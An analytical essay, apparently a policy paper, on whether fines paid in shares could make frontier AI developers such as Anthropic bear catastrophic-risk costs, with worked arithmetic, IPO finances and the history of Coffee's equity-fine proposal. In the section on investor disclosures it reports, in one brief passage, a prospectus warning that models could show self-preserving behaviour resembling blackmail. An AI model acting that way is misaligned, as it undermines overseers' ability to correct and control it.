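# Paying in shares: can equity-based penalties make frontier AI developers bear the cost of catastrophic risk?

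## Why fines fall short when a company cannot pay for the harm

Equity-based penalties are paid in shares instead of cash, by a company or the people who run it. A court might order a company to issue new shares to a fund for the people it has harmed, which leaves every existing owner with a smaller portion of the business. Or a board might cancel shares already awarded to executives. Coffee (1981) discussed fines in shares in *No Soul to Damn*, an article on how to punish corporations.

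Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are a natural case for equity-based penalties. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the industry itself recognizes that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through chemical and biological weapons. Much of the younger companies' value lies in software and staff, not in money they could pay out after a disaster. Whether paying in shares would make developers more careful depends on an older problem in the economics of law, which arises whenever someone can cause more harm than they can pay for.

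### Liability and care

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. It compensates victims and gives companies a financial reason to prevent accidents.

Economists write this as a sum. Let x be what the company spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident once it has spent that much, and H the harm an accident would do. The total cost to society is then

x + p(x) × H

Each additional dollar spent on precaution reduces the chance of an accident by less than the one before. Spending should stop when one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A company that must pay H in full after every accident will stop at that point without a regulator's instruction, because the expected harm is also its own expected cost. Economists say that such a company internalizes the harm.

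The argument breaks down if the company cannot pay H. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the standard account, three years after Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, had analyzed the point in a simpler model without insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage exactly like one that does $30,000 of damage, since the loss to that person is $30,000 either way. The same goes for an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage. If A is the most a company can lose, it chooses x to minimise

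x + p(x) × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) means whichever of the two is smaller. When A is smaller, the size of the harm drops out of the company's calculation altogether. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, show that in this basic model a company with too few assets takes the same care as a rich company that pays for only a fraction A/H of the accidents it causes.

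### An imaginary developer

Take an imaginary developer worth $1,000 billion, with $50 billion of that in cash. By spending $3 billion on security and testing, it could cut the chance of a $5,000 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. (Nobody knows such chances this precisely. The round numbers only make the arithmetic easy to follow.)

| The most the developer can lose | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Saving |
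|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (its cash) | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $1,000 billion (the whole company) | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $5,000 billion (the full harm) | $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |

If the developer can lose only its cash, spending $3 billion on the precaution would save it half a billion, so it does not spend the money. If it can lose its whole value, the precaution saves it $10 billion, and it does spend. In either case, the precaution would benefit society by $50 billion, or $47 billion after subtracting its cost.

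The developer breaks even with $300 billion at risk, because 1% of that is $3 billion. It can therefore make the right decision here without being worth as much as the harm, but it needs to have much more than its cash at risk. Even a developer with its entire value at risk would turn down some good precautions, such as the same cut in risk at a cost of $15 billion, which would still be well worth it for society.

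The developer's incentive to take precautions also depends on how likely it is to be held liable. If it expects only a one-in-four chance that courts would trace the catastrophe to its model and make it pay, its expected saving falls from $10 billion to $2.5 billion. The $3 billion precaution then costs the developer more than it saves, even if the penalty would take the whole company.

Fines are even less effective at encouraging precautions that make a disaster smaller without making it less likely. Lifeboats are the classic example, and a system for containing a runaway AI model early might be another. Suppose such a system would cut the damage from $5,000 billion to $2,000 billion in a disaster with a 1% chance of happening. Society would save an expected $30 billion, but the developer would save nothing because it would lose its entire $1,000 billion either way. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan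 find that a company in this position either stays solvent by taking full care or takes no care at all.

The calculations so far assume strict liability, under which a company pays for every accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law required the $3 billion precaution, a developer that took it would owe nothing, while one that skipped it would run a 2% risk of losing everything. The precaution would then pay for itself once the developer had $150 billion to lose, half the earlier figure. This is why Shavell thinks the problem is less severe under negligence. But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a negligent defendant may escape payment by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. In the example, the precaution only halves the 2% risk. If courts excuse the developer for the half that would remain, the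 break-even point returns to $300 billion.

The economist Randolph Beard pointed out one exception in 1990. A company near bankruptcy may take too much care, because money spent on precautions is money that victims can no longer collect, which gives the company a kind of discount on care. This discount hardly matters for rare catastrophes. For our developer, it would be 1% of its $3 billion, or $30 million.

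A judgment-proof company may also take on projects that it should not, whether or not it takes precautions. Suppose releasing a new model carries the risks above, with the precaution already in place. The full cost is $53 billion, made up of $3 billion for the precaution and $50 billion in expected harm, but the developer counts only $13 billion of this. If it expects to earn $30 billion from the release, it goes ahead, and society is $23 billion worse off.

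### Limited liability, debt and insurance

Limited liability is one reason A has a ceiling, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If the developer does $5,000 billion of harm and the company is worth $1,000 billion, its shareholders do not owe the other $4,000 billion, however rich they are. Logue (1994), in *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem*, notes that this undermines both purposes of liability, since the injurer has too little reason to prevent the harm and the victims go partly unpaid.

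Borrowing further reduces the most that owners can lose. If another developer's business is also worth $1,000 billion, but the developer has borrowed $400 billion against it through secured loans (loans that give the lender first claim on particular assets), its owners have only $600 billion to lose. In bankruptcy, secured lenders are paid before victims, as Hansmann and Kraakman explain in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, so debt both weakens the owners' reason to take care and reduces what victims can collect.

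Their own remedy is to make shareholders pay, each in proportion to their holding, when a company cannot cover the harm it does to outsiders. LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, would put the duty on whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, partly because collecting from thousands of scattered shareholders could take thousands of lawsuits. Others doubt that there is much to fix. Schley calls limited liability a "phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. That is a fair challenge for everyday accidents. It carries less weight for a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening, since a long record with no unpaid victims is just what one would expect to see before the first one. (Evidence from banks and oil drillers also suggests that owners do behave differently when they have more to lose.)

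A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance. After our developer takes the precaution, a fair premium for full cover would be $50 billion, while its own expected loss would be only $10 billion. The other four-fifths of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on somebody else. A law could require the developer to buy cover. Shavell finds that this works well if insurers can see how careful the company is and price the policy accordingly, but that it can backfire if they cannot, because a fully insured company bears none of the loss. The available cover is also limited. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion, which is 0.4% of the harm in the example.

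### What a company can pay and what it is worth

A company's cash limit is the most it can pay without closing, and its value limit is what the whole company is worth. For the imaginary developer, these are $50 billion and $1,000 billion.

A company can pay a fine somewhat larger than its cash on hand by borrowing or paying in installments. But Coffee expected banks to be wary of lending large sums to a company that had just been convicted and probably faced more lawsuits.

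In theory, the cash limit should not affect deterrence, because bankruptcy already puts the whole company at stake. If a court orders the developer to pay $5,000 billion, the developer goes bankrupt, and its creditors and victims can take everything it has. Why, then, would a developer act as if it could lose only its cash?

One reason is that the developer may not believe it will face a fine large enough to close it. Closing a large company also hurts its workers and customers, and judges "pull their punches" when a fine would force a closure, according to Coffee (2022) in *Crime and the Corporation*. If the developer expects every fine to stop near $50 billion, it will weigh its risks against a $50 billion fine, even if the law allows a larger one.

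Bankruptcy can also destroy some of a company's value. A power company in bankruptcy still has its power stations, but Trout observes that the assets of AI startups are mostly intangible property or staff who can leave, and that California does not enforce the contract clauses that would keep staff from joining a competitor. If a messy bankruptcy destroyed half of the developer's value, its victims would be dividing $500 billion instead of $1,000 billion.

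A fine paid in shares lets the company keep its cash and go on trading, while a victims' fund or the state becomes a part owner. This makes the biggest difference for fines between $50 billion and $1,000 billion, which are too large to pay in cash and too small to justify taking the whole company. Shares don't help with the part of a fine above $1,000 billion, because nobody can own more than all of a company. Victims who accept shares also do worse if the company fails later, because shareholders are paid after ordinary creditors, while people with unpaid legal claims rank equally with those creditors.

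Trout doubts that any of this is the main problem with AI developers. The big technology companies could absorb a $20 billion bill, and he thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence distort decisions more. He does not think the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash on hand. He adds that the simple model ignores future profits.

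The point about profits seems to favor shares. A share is a claim on future profits, so a penalty in shares takes some of those profits away, which a requirement to hold cash does not. The point about the race is harder to answer, because a founder who thinks coming second means losing everything may not be deterred by a 1% chance of losing everything some other way.

### How a fine in shares works

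A share is a portion of a company's ownership, or equity, which is worth whatever remains after the company's debts. When a company issues new shares to someone else and gets nothing in return, its total value stays the same but is divided among more shares, so each existing owner's portion shrinks. Existing owners pay the fine through this dilution.

Suppose the developer has one billion shares, worth $1,000 each, and a court fines it $100 billion. The fund should end up with a fraction f of the company, where f is the fine divided by the company's value, here 10%. It is tempting to issue 10% more shares, or 100 million. That gives the fund too little, because the new shares also enlarge the total: 100 million out of 1,100 million is about 9.1%, worth roughly $91 billion. If N is the number of existing shares and n the number of new ones, the fund's portion is n / (N + n). Setting that equal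 to f and solving for n gives

n = N × f / (1 − f)

A 10% stake requires about 111 million new shares. The share price falls from $1,000 to $900, the fund's holding is worth $100 billion, and the existing shareholders together lose $100 billion. The developer keeps all of its $50 billion in cash.

The number of new shares needed rises quickly with the size of the fund's stake. Giving the fund half of the company takes one billion new shares, and giving it 90% takes nine billion. No finite number of new shares can give it the whole company, but 99% is close enough for most purposes.

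The formula also depends on the company's value, and news of a catastrophe would probably drive the developer's share price down before any court set a fine. If the company's value had dropped to $400 billion by then, the same $100 billion fine would take 25% of the company, or about 333 million new shares. If it had dropped below $100 billion, no number of new shares could cover the fine.

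## What a frontier developer could pay: Anthropic and its rivals in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the frontier developer whose finances are easiest to assess, because it had to publish them before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It is worth a little over $1,000 billion, like the imaginary developer, but has about five times as much cash, so it could pay much larger fines before it had to hand over any shares.

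### What the company is worth

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had planned, and they began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. Anthropic (2026) reported that the public bought 1,127 million shares for $93.5 billion, and the company received $91.6 billion of that. It also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

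Anthropic's total value depends on which shares one counts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic expected to have 13.09 billion shares after the sale. Anthropic then enlarged the sale by 302 million shares, bringing the total to about 13.4 billion, worth $1.11 trillion at $83 each.

Staff also hold stock options (rights to buy shares at a price fixed in advance) and awards that turn into shares over time, which together add about 2.8 billion shares. Including them gives a fully diluted value of about $1.35 trillion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares, but the filing accounts for only 16.2 billion. The lowest figure, $1.1 trillion, excludes the options and awards. It is the most cautious estimate of what owners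 have at stake, since some of the awards are for work staff have yet to do.

The choice of share count would affect how much of the company a victims' fund ends up owning. If a court gave the fund 10% of the existing shares, its stake would fall to about 8.4% once staff had turned all their options and awards into shares. To keep the fund at 10%, the court would have to use the fully diluted count in the dilution formula.

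The share price has also moved a lot. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). They later rose 34% in a week (Moadel, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, 2026) and traded near $120 on December 3 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). At that price the existing shares were worth $1.6 trillion, half a trillion dollars more than two weeks before. If a judge had converted a cash sum into shares, the choice of date could have changed the size of the fund's stake by almost a third.

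### Cash, losses and bills to come

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter post on the prospectus (the document a company must publish before it sells shares). The November sales brought in another $117.6 billion, for a total of roughly $250 billion before bankers' fees and any money earned or spent after June.

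Anthropic's large net losses have little to do with its ability to pay. The Milwaukee Sun gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, most of it from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it had promised the lenders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The ordinary business came close to breaking even. Parekh reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports another $567 million for the third quarter, on revenue of $17.0 billion.

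Anthropic's spending commitments are a bigger worry. Its final prospectus listed about $900.9 billion in commitments for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments*, 2026). Anthropic can't cancel many of these contracts, or must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it (Almazora, *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*, 2026). Sales at late October's pace would bring in about $81 billion over a year, enough to cover the next year's commitments but with little left for salaries and other expenses. Anthropic therefore could not hand over all of its $250 billion without putting later payments in doubt.

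These contracts would also reduce what victims could collect in a bankruptcy, because suppliers' claims for broken contracts would rank equally with theirs. If a $500 billion judgment bankrupted Anthropic, the business sold for $600 billion, and suppliers claimed $300 billion for contracts it could no longer honor, there would be $800 billion of claims on $600 billion. Everyone would get 75 cents on the dollar, so the victims would collect $375 billion. Without the suppliers' claims, the victims would be paid in full.

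Insurance would add little to what Anthropic could pay. If Trout is right that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, the largest possible policy would equal 8% of Anthropic's cash.

### What Anthropic tells investors about catastrophe

Anthropic warns in the prospectus that without appropriate safeguards advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Almazora quotes other passages in which the company warns that its models could show "self-preserving behaviors", including conduct resembling blackmail, and that using AI to speed up its research may let it improve its models faster than it can develop safety measures for them.

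Investors may not take this very seriously. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the document that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Simeon Hyman, an investment strategist at ProShares quoted by Almazora, tells investors that safety incidents could bring closer regulation, higher compliance costs and delayed products, but does not mention paying damages.

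Whether equity fines would work depends partly on how investors see the risk. Shareholders can push a company to be careful only if they think carelessness could cost them money, and the share price will reflect that possibility only if buyers have some idea of the risk. An investor who expects a safety failure would only delay a product launch has little reason to ask how the company would pay for a disaster.

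### Who owns Anthropic

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, three of which carry no claim on the company's profits or assets.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
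| F | The seven founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | None |
| E | Staff other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their job is to keep the company to its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general votes, however many other shares exist.

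Dilution would therefore fall entirely on holders of Class A and Class N shares, and it would not change who controls the company. A victims' fund that owned a tenth of Anthropic through Class A shares would have less than a tenth of the votes, and the founders would still have 50.1%. The founders would lose money on any ordinary shares they own. The trustees, who choose most of the board, would lose nothing, because they are meant to have no financial stake in the company. A financial penalty can therefore influence them only through their concern for the company and its purpose. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and staff together can overrule the trust, which looks to him more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

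The biggest outside owners are Amazon, with nearly 15% of the stock, and Google, with 14%, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*. A fine that cut the $83 share price by a tenth would cost each of them roughly $16 billion. Both could easily bear that loss and would want to avoid it, but it is less clear what they could do to prevent it. Google's latest purchase was of Class N shares, which have no votes.

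Amazon and Google are also suppliers. Almazora lists Anthropic's commitments as at least $110 billion to Amazon and about $114.5 billion to Google. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that they and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A fine in shares would hurt Amazon and Google as owners, but Anthropic would keep the cash it needs to pay them as suppliers. A cash fine large enough to stop those payments would hurt them in both roles, so in that respect it would give them more reason to press Anthropic to be careful.

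Staff have the most direct influence on how carefully Anthropic builds its models, and they have a lot to lose. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that they held about 1.8 billion options, at an average purchase price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other awards. At $83 a share, these were worth nearly $250 billion. The same 10% fall in the share price would cost staff about $24 billion. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees at the end of September, and by one estimate that Cameron cites, as many as 2,800 of them had holdings worth more than $10 million, so each of those people would lose at least $1 million.

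### Selling before the penalty arrives

A penalty in shares falls on whoever owns the company at the time. A catastrophe might come years after the decisions that caused it, and by then some of the people who made them may have sold their shares to a pension fund.

Existing holders sold only 23.6 million shares in the listing, worth about $2 billion, or 2% of the public sale. But the listing created a market in which staff and early investors can sell much more. Companies usually bar insiders from selling for a set period after a listing, known as a lock-up. Moadel points to insider sales and the end of the lock-ups as the next test of the share price.

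Shareholders can avoid part of an equity fine by selling early if they know more about the risk than buyers do. When buyers know the odds, a 1% chance of a fine that takes half the company lowers the share price by 0.5%, so sellers bear the expected cost when they sell. But if staff have seen test results that put the chance at 10%, the fair discount is 5%, and a seller who accepts a 0.5% discount passes nine-tenths of the expected penalty to the buyer. The people who know most about a danger therefore have the most to gain by selling early. Dilution alone cannot prevent this, but a clawback or a longer lock-up could.

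### OpenAI, SpaceX and Google

OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public and is likely to list in 2027, according to the Milwaukee Sun. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026. Until it lists, a court fining it in shares would have to rely on figures like that one, which a company negotiates with new investors from time to time.

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI would lose money from an equity fine. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, this nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% and Microsoft received about 27%, though later share sales have diluted both. The drawback is that around a quarter of the fine would come out of a charity's funds. Someone who thinks the foundation would spend the money well might see little gain in moving it to a victims' fund.

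SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and went public that June. In November it was worth about $1.95 trillion, according to The Straits Times. The combined company could pay for much more harm caused by its AI models than xAI could have alone, as long as a court can reach the assets of the rocket and satellite business. If SpaceX keeps its AI business in a separate subsidiary, limited liability could protect the rest of the group, since a parent company does not usually owe its subsidiary's debts.

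Google is the least judgment-proof of the four because its AI unit is part of Alphabet, which had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025. But Alphabet's size weakens the effect of dilution on each shareholder. A $100 billion fine would take about 9% of Anthropic but only about 3% of a company worth $3 trillion. An AI researcher at Google would lose about a third as much as one at Anthropic with the same wealth in shares, and most of the loss would fall on people who invested in a search and advertising business. As a shareholder, Google would also bear about 14% of any fine on Anthropic.

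### The fines already in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, creates similar duties and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

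The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so the most it could owe for a breach in 2026 is about $138 million. If its revenue for 2026 comes to about $53 billion, as its pace in late October implies, the limit for 2027 will be $1.6 billion. Alphabet's limit is already around $12 billion.

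Federal law could override the state rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot cancel a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. The outcome matters little for deterrence, because a penalty of a few million dollars is too small to affect the decisions of a company with $250 billion in cash.

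All of these fines are for breaking rules, regardless of the harm caused. A developer that published its framework and followed it could cause a disaster and owe no fine, while another could owe the maximum for hiding an incident that hurt nobody. Victims could sue for their losses, and no such limit would apply, but they would have to prove that the developer's model caused those losses.

Anthropic would save money by skipping the imaginary developer's $3 billion precaution even if it were certain to receive the maximum European fine of $138 million.

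### Is Anthropic judgment-proof?

The table shows how much of three harms of different sizes Anthropic could cover with the largest fine it could owe in 2026, with its cash, and with the value of the whole company at $83 a share.

| Harm | Largest statutory fine ($138 million) | Cash (about $250 billion) | Whole company (about $1,110 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.7% | 100% | 100% |
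| $500 billion | 0.03% | 50% | 100% |
| $10 trillion | 0.001% | 2.5% | 11% |

Anthropic is not judgment-proof for a $20 billion harm because it could pay in cash. A penalty in shares would only let it keep that cash for other bills. Its cash falls just short of the $300 billion at which the $3 billion precaution breaks even, and its total value is well past that amount. The case for shares is therefore weaker at Anthropic than in the example, where cash covered only a sixth of the break-even amount. The case is stronger after excluding from Anthropic's cash the $70.7 billion it has promised to spend within a year.

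Shares matter most for harms like the one in the middle row, but the 100% figure there assumes that the company keeps its value after the disaster. If the share price halved, Anthropic would be worth about $555 billion, and victims owed $500 billion would need 90% of the company. For a $10 trillion harm, giving victims the entire company at its full pre-disaster value would still leave 89% of their losses uncompensated.

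## The equity fine: a 1981 proposal and the bills that followed

The fines that California, New York and the European Union can impose on frontier developers are all payable in cash. In 1981, the law professor John Coffee proposed collecting the largest corporate fines in shares instead. Under his "equity fine", a court would order a convicted company to issue new shares to a fund for crime victims. He had price-fixers, polluters and makers of unsafe products in mind. Law reformers in Australia and Scotland later considered the idea, but neither country adopted it.

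### The deterrence trap

A company tempted to break the law compares what it would gain with what it expects to lose. If G is the gain and q is the chance that the state catches and convicts the company, a fine F deters only if

F > G / q

In Coffee's 1981 example, a company with $10 million could make $1 million from a crime. If the chance of conviction is 8%, a fine must exceed $12.5 million to deter the crime, but the company doesn't have that much. Coffee called this limit the deterrence trap. Later writers use the term more broadly, for the problem that a fine large enough to deter would close the company, so courts impose a smaller one.

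The trap matters most for offenses that are easy to hide. A price-fixing ring involves several companies and tends to leak, but a safety violation may be known only within one firm, and people exposed to a toxic product may never find out. Similarly, if an AI developer ignored an alarming test result, perhaps only its own staff would know. Coffee, in *Rehabilitating Corporate Criminal Liability*, puts the chance of getting caught at probably under 25% for many white-collar crimes. At 25%, the fine has to be four times the gain to offset it.

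### Who pays a cash fine

Shareholders bear a cash fine first, because their shares lose value. If the fine is large, lenders also suffer, since the company is more likely to default. Workers may lose their jobs, and customers may pay higher prices if the company has few competitors. Coffee calls this the "overspill" of a fine.

An economist might reply that a fine is a past cost, so it gives a company no reason to close a profitable plant. Coffee answers that companies often keep weak operations going until a financial crisis forces them to cut, and that a fine can cause such a crisis.

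Officials know this and reduce penalties. Between 1967 and 1970, the maximum fine for an antitrust offense was $50,000 per count, and the US Justice Department asked for the maximum in fewer than a third of the cases it won. More recently, Atkinson's *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, and Capital Structure* finds that the vast majority of government bodies that penalize organizations have policies for reducing penalties that would hurt employees, customers or others. Officials apply these policies but often misjudge the finances of the listed companies whose penalties they reduce.

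### How small the fines are

In his 2022 article, Coffee cites the law professor Brandon Garrett, who compared fines on public corporations between 2001 and 2012 with the companies' market values. The average fine was 0.04% of market value, or 0.09% including restitution and surrendered profits. Anthropic was worth $1,110 billion at its listing price, and 0.04% of that is $444 million, about three times the largest European fine it could owe for a breach in 2026.

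A low average fine does not prove that fines are too small, because the typical offense may also have earned little. Comparing a fine with the gain from the offense is more informative, but courts and prosecutors rarely establish both figures. In one case that Coffee takes from Garrett, the bank Standard Chartered allegedly hid some $240 billion of illegal transactions with Iranian clients and gained about $7 billion from them. It paid $674 million in criminal and civil penalties, less than a tenth of the gain. If the chance of detection had been 25%, a deterrent penalty would have been $28 billion, which Coffee thinks would almost certainly have bankrupted the bank.

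He also points out that share prices seldom fall when a company's fine is announced. Facebook's rose 1.8% on the day of its $5 billion penalty in 2019. This is weaker evidence, because investors may have expected worse, and Coffee notes that the price often drops earlier, when news of the investigation breaks.

### How the equity fine would work

Coffee's 2022 example is a company worth $20 billion that a court wants to fine $4 billion. The fund must own 20% of the company after it receives its shares. If there are one billion shares at $20 each, the dilution formula gives

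n = 1 billion × 0.2 / 0.8 = 250 million

The company therefore issues 25% more shares. The price falls to $16, the fund's holding is worth $4 billion, and the company has as much cash as before.

Coffee uses the company's value before the crime became public. If the court used a later price, after investors had marked the shares down in expectation of a fine, the owners would pay twice. But using the earlier value also makes victims share the damage from the scandal. If the news cut the company's value to $12 billion, the fund's 20% would be worth $2.4 billion. The shortfall could be much larger after an AI catastrophe.

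The fund's trustee would have the ordinary duty to diversify, so it would sell the shares instead of staying on to run the company, and use the money to compensate victims. Coffee expects this to be faster and cheaper than a class action, in which lawyers typically ask for 25% to 30% of the recovery. Any surplus could go to victims of other companies that had gone bankrupt.

He also suggests capping the fine at double the company's gain or double the victims' loss. By his own arithmetic, a cap based on gain can be too low, since a company with a 25% chance of conviction must face a fine of four times its gain. Double the gain is enough only if the chance of conviction is at least 50%. A cap based on loss allows a large fine after a catastrophe but only a small one after a near miss, an incident that did limited harm but could plausibly have been a catastrophe.

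Two legal questions arise in the United States. A company's charter, its founding document, limits how many shares it may issue, and in 1819 the Supreme Court held in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* that a charter is a contract the state cannot simply rewrite. Justice Story observed in the same case that a state could reserve the right to change a charter when granting it, and almost all states have since done so. Coffee's statute would use this "reserved power" to let the sentencing court authorize more shares. He added in 1981 that many states can already dissolve a company under conditions that a serious crime probably meets, so taking part of it is a milder step. (Whether a government can take shares without a statute is a separate question, which arose over AIG and Intel.)

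Coffee presents the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines as a safeguard for shareholders, because courts could overturn a disproportionate equity fine. But he also lists the ban among the reasons cash fines stay low, since prosecutors may accept less to avoid years of appeals. Although a company fined in shares could no longer threaten layoffs, it could still use the prospect of appeals to negotiate a smaller fine.

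### Pressure on managers and investors

An equity fine also affects managers who own shares or options. In the $20 billion example, an executive with the right to buy shares at $18 could make $2 a share by exercising it before the fine, but nothing once the price falls to $16. Coffee also expected managers to fear a takeover, because a buyer could start by acquiring the fund's large block of shares. He suggested a rising scale for repeat offenders, such as 1% of the company for a first conviction, 5% for a second and 20% for a third.

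Investors would also have a reason to pay less for shares in companies that looked likely to break the law, so some of the penalty would take effect before any crime. Coffee thought the penalty especially useful against young, fast-growing companies that have little cash and whose main asset is the profit they may make later.

The takeover threat would do little at Anthropic, because a buyer could not outvote the founders. The effect on pay would be stronger, but staff options would not become worthless, as those in the example above did, because their average purchase price is only $2.91.

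### Australia and Scotland

In *Sentencing* (1987), the Australian Law Reform Commission invited comments on equity fines as one of eight possible penalties for companies, along with dissolution, publicity orders and disqualification from government contracts. *Equity fines for corporate crime*, an article that argues for reviving the idea, goes too far in describing the commission as having embraced it. The commission's paper also proposed that courts stop treating general deterrence, which means discouraging others from committing the same offense, as a goal of sentencing, although Coffee's case for equity fines relies largely on that goal.

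The New South Wales Law Reform Commission rejected equity fines in 2003. It found them unfair to shareholders, hard to administer, limited in scope and unlikely to deter, and thought they might make serious wrongdoing seem like something with a price. The federal Australian Law Reform Commission later proposed a range of non-monetary penalties in *Strengthening Sentencing Processes and Outcomes for Corporations*, along with a national scheme for debarment, which usually means exclusion from government contracts.

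Scotland's interest in equity fines began with an explosion at a Glasgow plastics factory in 2004 that killed nine people and injured 33. The judge who fined the companies responsible said that a fine they could pay while staying in business and providing jobs did not reflect the harm done. Bill Wilson, a Scottish National Party member of the Scottish Parliament, proposed letting courts order listed companies to issue and sell new shares, with the proceeds going to the courts. SHP Online's *Equity fines mooted as fairer penalty for safety breaches* cites research by the Centre for Corporate Accountability showing that most large companies convicted of safety offenses involving a death paid less than 0.14% of their turnover in fines.

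Wilson introduced the *Criminal Sentencing (Equity Fines) (Scotland) Bill* (2010) in the Scottish Parliament on June 1, although the parliament's Presiding Officer had ruled that its subject was reserved to the UK Parliament. The ruling did not address whether equity fines would work. In *Holyrood Needs Powers to Penalise Corporate Criminality* (2010), Wilson said he hoped lawmakers elsewhere would take up the idea. The parliament announced the bill's withdrawal on November 25.

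The idea came up again in Scotland more than a decade later, when Monica Lennon, a Labour member, consulted on a law against ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment. The Herald reported that academics and campaign groups asked her to link the offense to equity fines, so that workers and communities would not suffer twice. One of the groups was the Scottish Hazards Campaign, which had welcomed Wilson's proposal. At that stage, Lennon planned to let courts take 10% of a polluter's turnover.

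### Objections and replies

The New South Wales commission thought most shareholders were innocent. Coffee replies that a cash fine hits the same shareholders and other people besides, and that most shareholders own several stocks while most employees have only one job. *Equity fines for corporate crime* relies on a more common reply, that shareholders profited from the crime. Coffee considers that argument misleading, because the people who profited may have sold their shares before anyone discovered the crime. He also suggested that shareholders could recover their losses by suing the managers responsible, but in a footnote to the same article he calls the obstacles to such lawsuits "overwhelming".

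Brent Fisse, an Australian scholar of corporate regulation, argued in 1990 that shareholders have too little power to improve a company's behavior and may sell their shares instead. He preferred probation and court orders that change how the company is run. *Equity fines for corporate crime* responds by citing the legal scholar Harry Glasbeek, who calculated that five shareholders controlled 54% of the shares in 100 major Australian companies. In 2022, Coffee made a similar point about the United States, where institutions hold on average over 70% of the stock of large companies and the three biggest asset managers hold over 23%.

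However, shareholders with power over a company may have little interest in using it. Suppose an asset manager with $4 trillion invested owns 8% of a company that is fined $4 billion. It loses $320 million, or 0.008% of its portfolio, and its clients bear that loss. Coffee concedes that such investors gain little from monitoring any one company, though much larger penalties might change this. Fisse's objection is even stronger for Anthropic, because its outside shareholders could not take control even if they all agreed.

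Another worry was that the state would profit from crime and that agencies holding shares would face a conflict of interest. The first objection would rule out ordinary fines too, since the state also keeps those. The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss, because a government that owned a tenth of an AI developer would lose money if it regulated that developer strictly. An independent trustee and a deadline for selling would limit this conflict. Under the Scottish proposal, investment firms would sell the shares within a fairly short period, such as 24 months. *Equity fines for corporate crime* counts the state's gain from a rising share price as a benefit, but that gain is what creates the conflict.

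The Australian Stock Exchange told the New South Wales inquiry that unpredictable share prices would make it hard to regulate when the shares are sold, but Australian pension funds already manage about $1.9 trillion in investments. For a frontier developer, the size of the sale is a bigger problem. At $83 a share, a tenth of Anthropic is worth $111 billion, more than the $93.5 billion the public paid in its record listing. A trustee would have to sell that many shares gradually or at a discount, and the fund would bear the risk of the price falling in the meantime.

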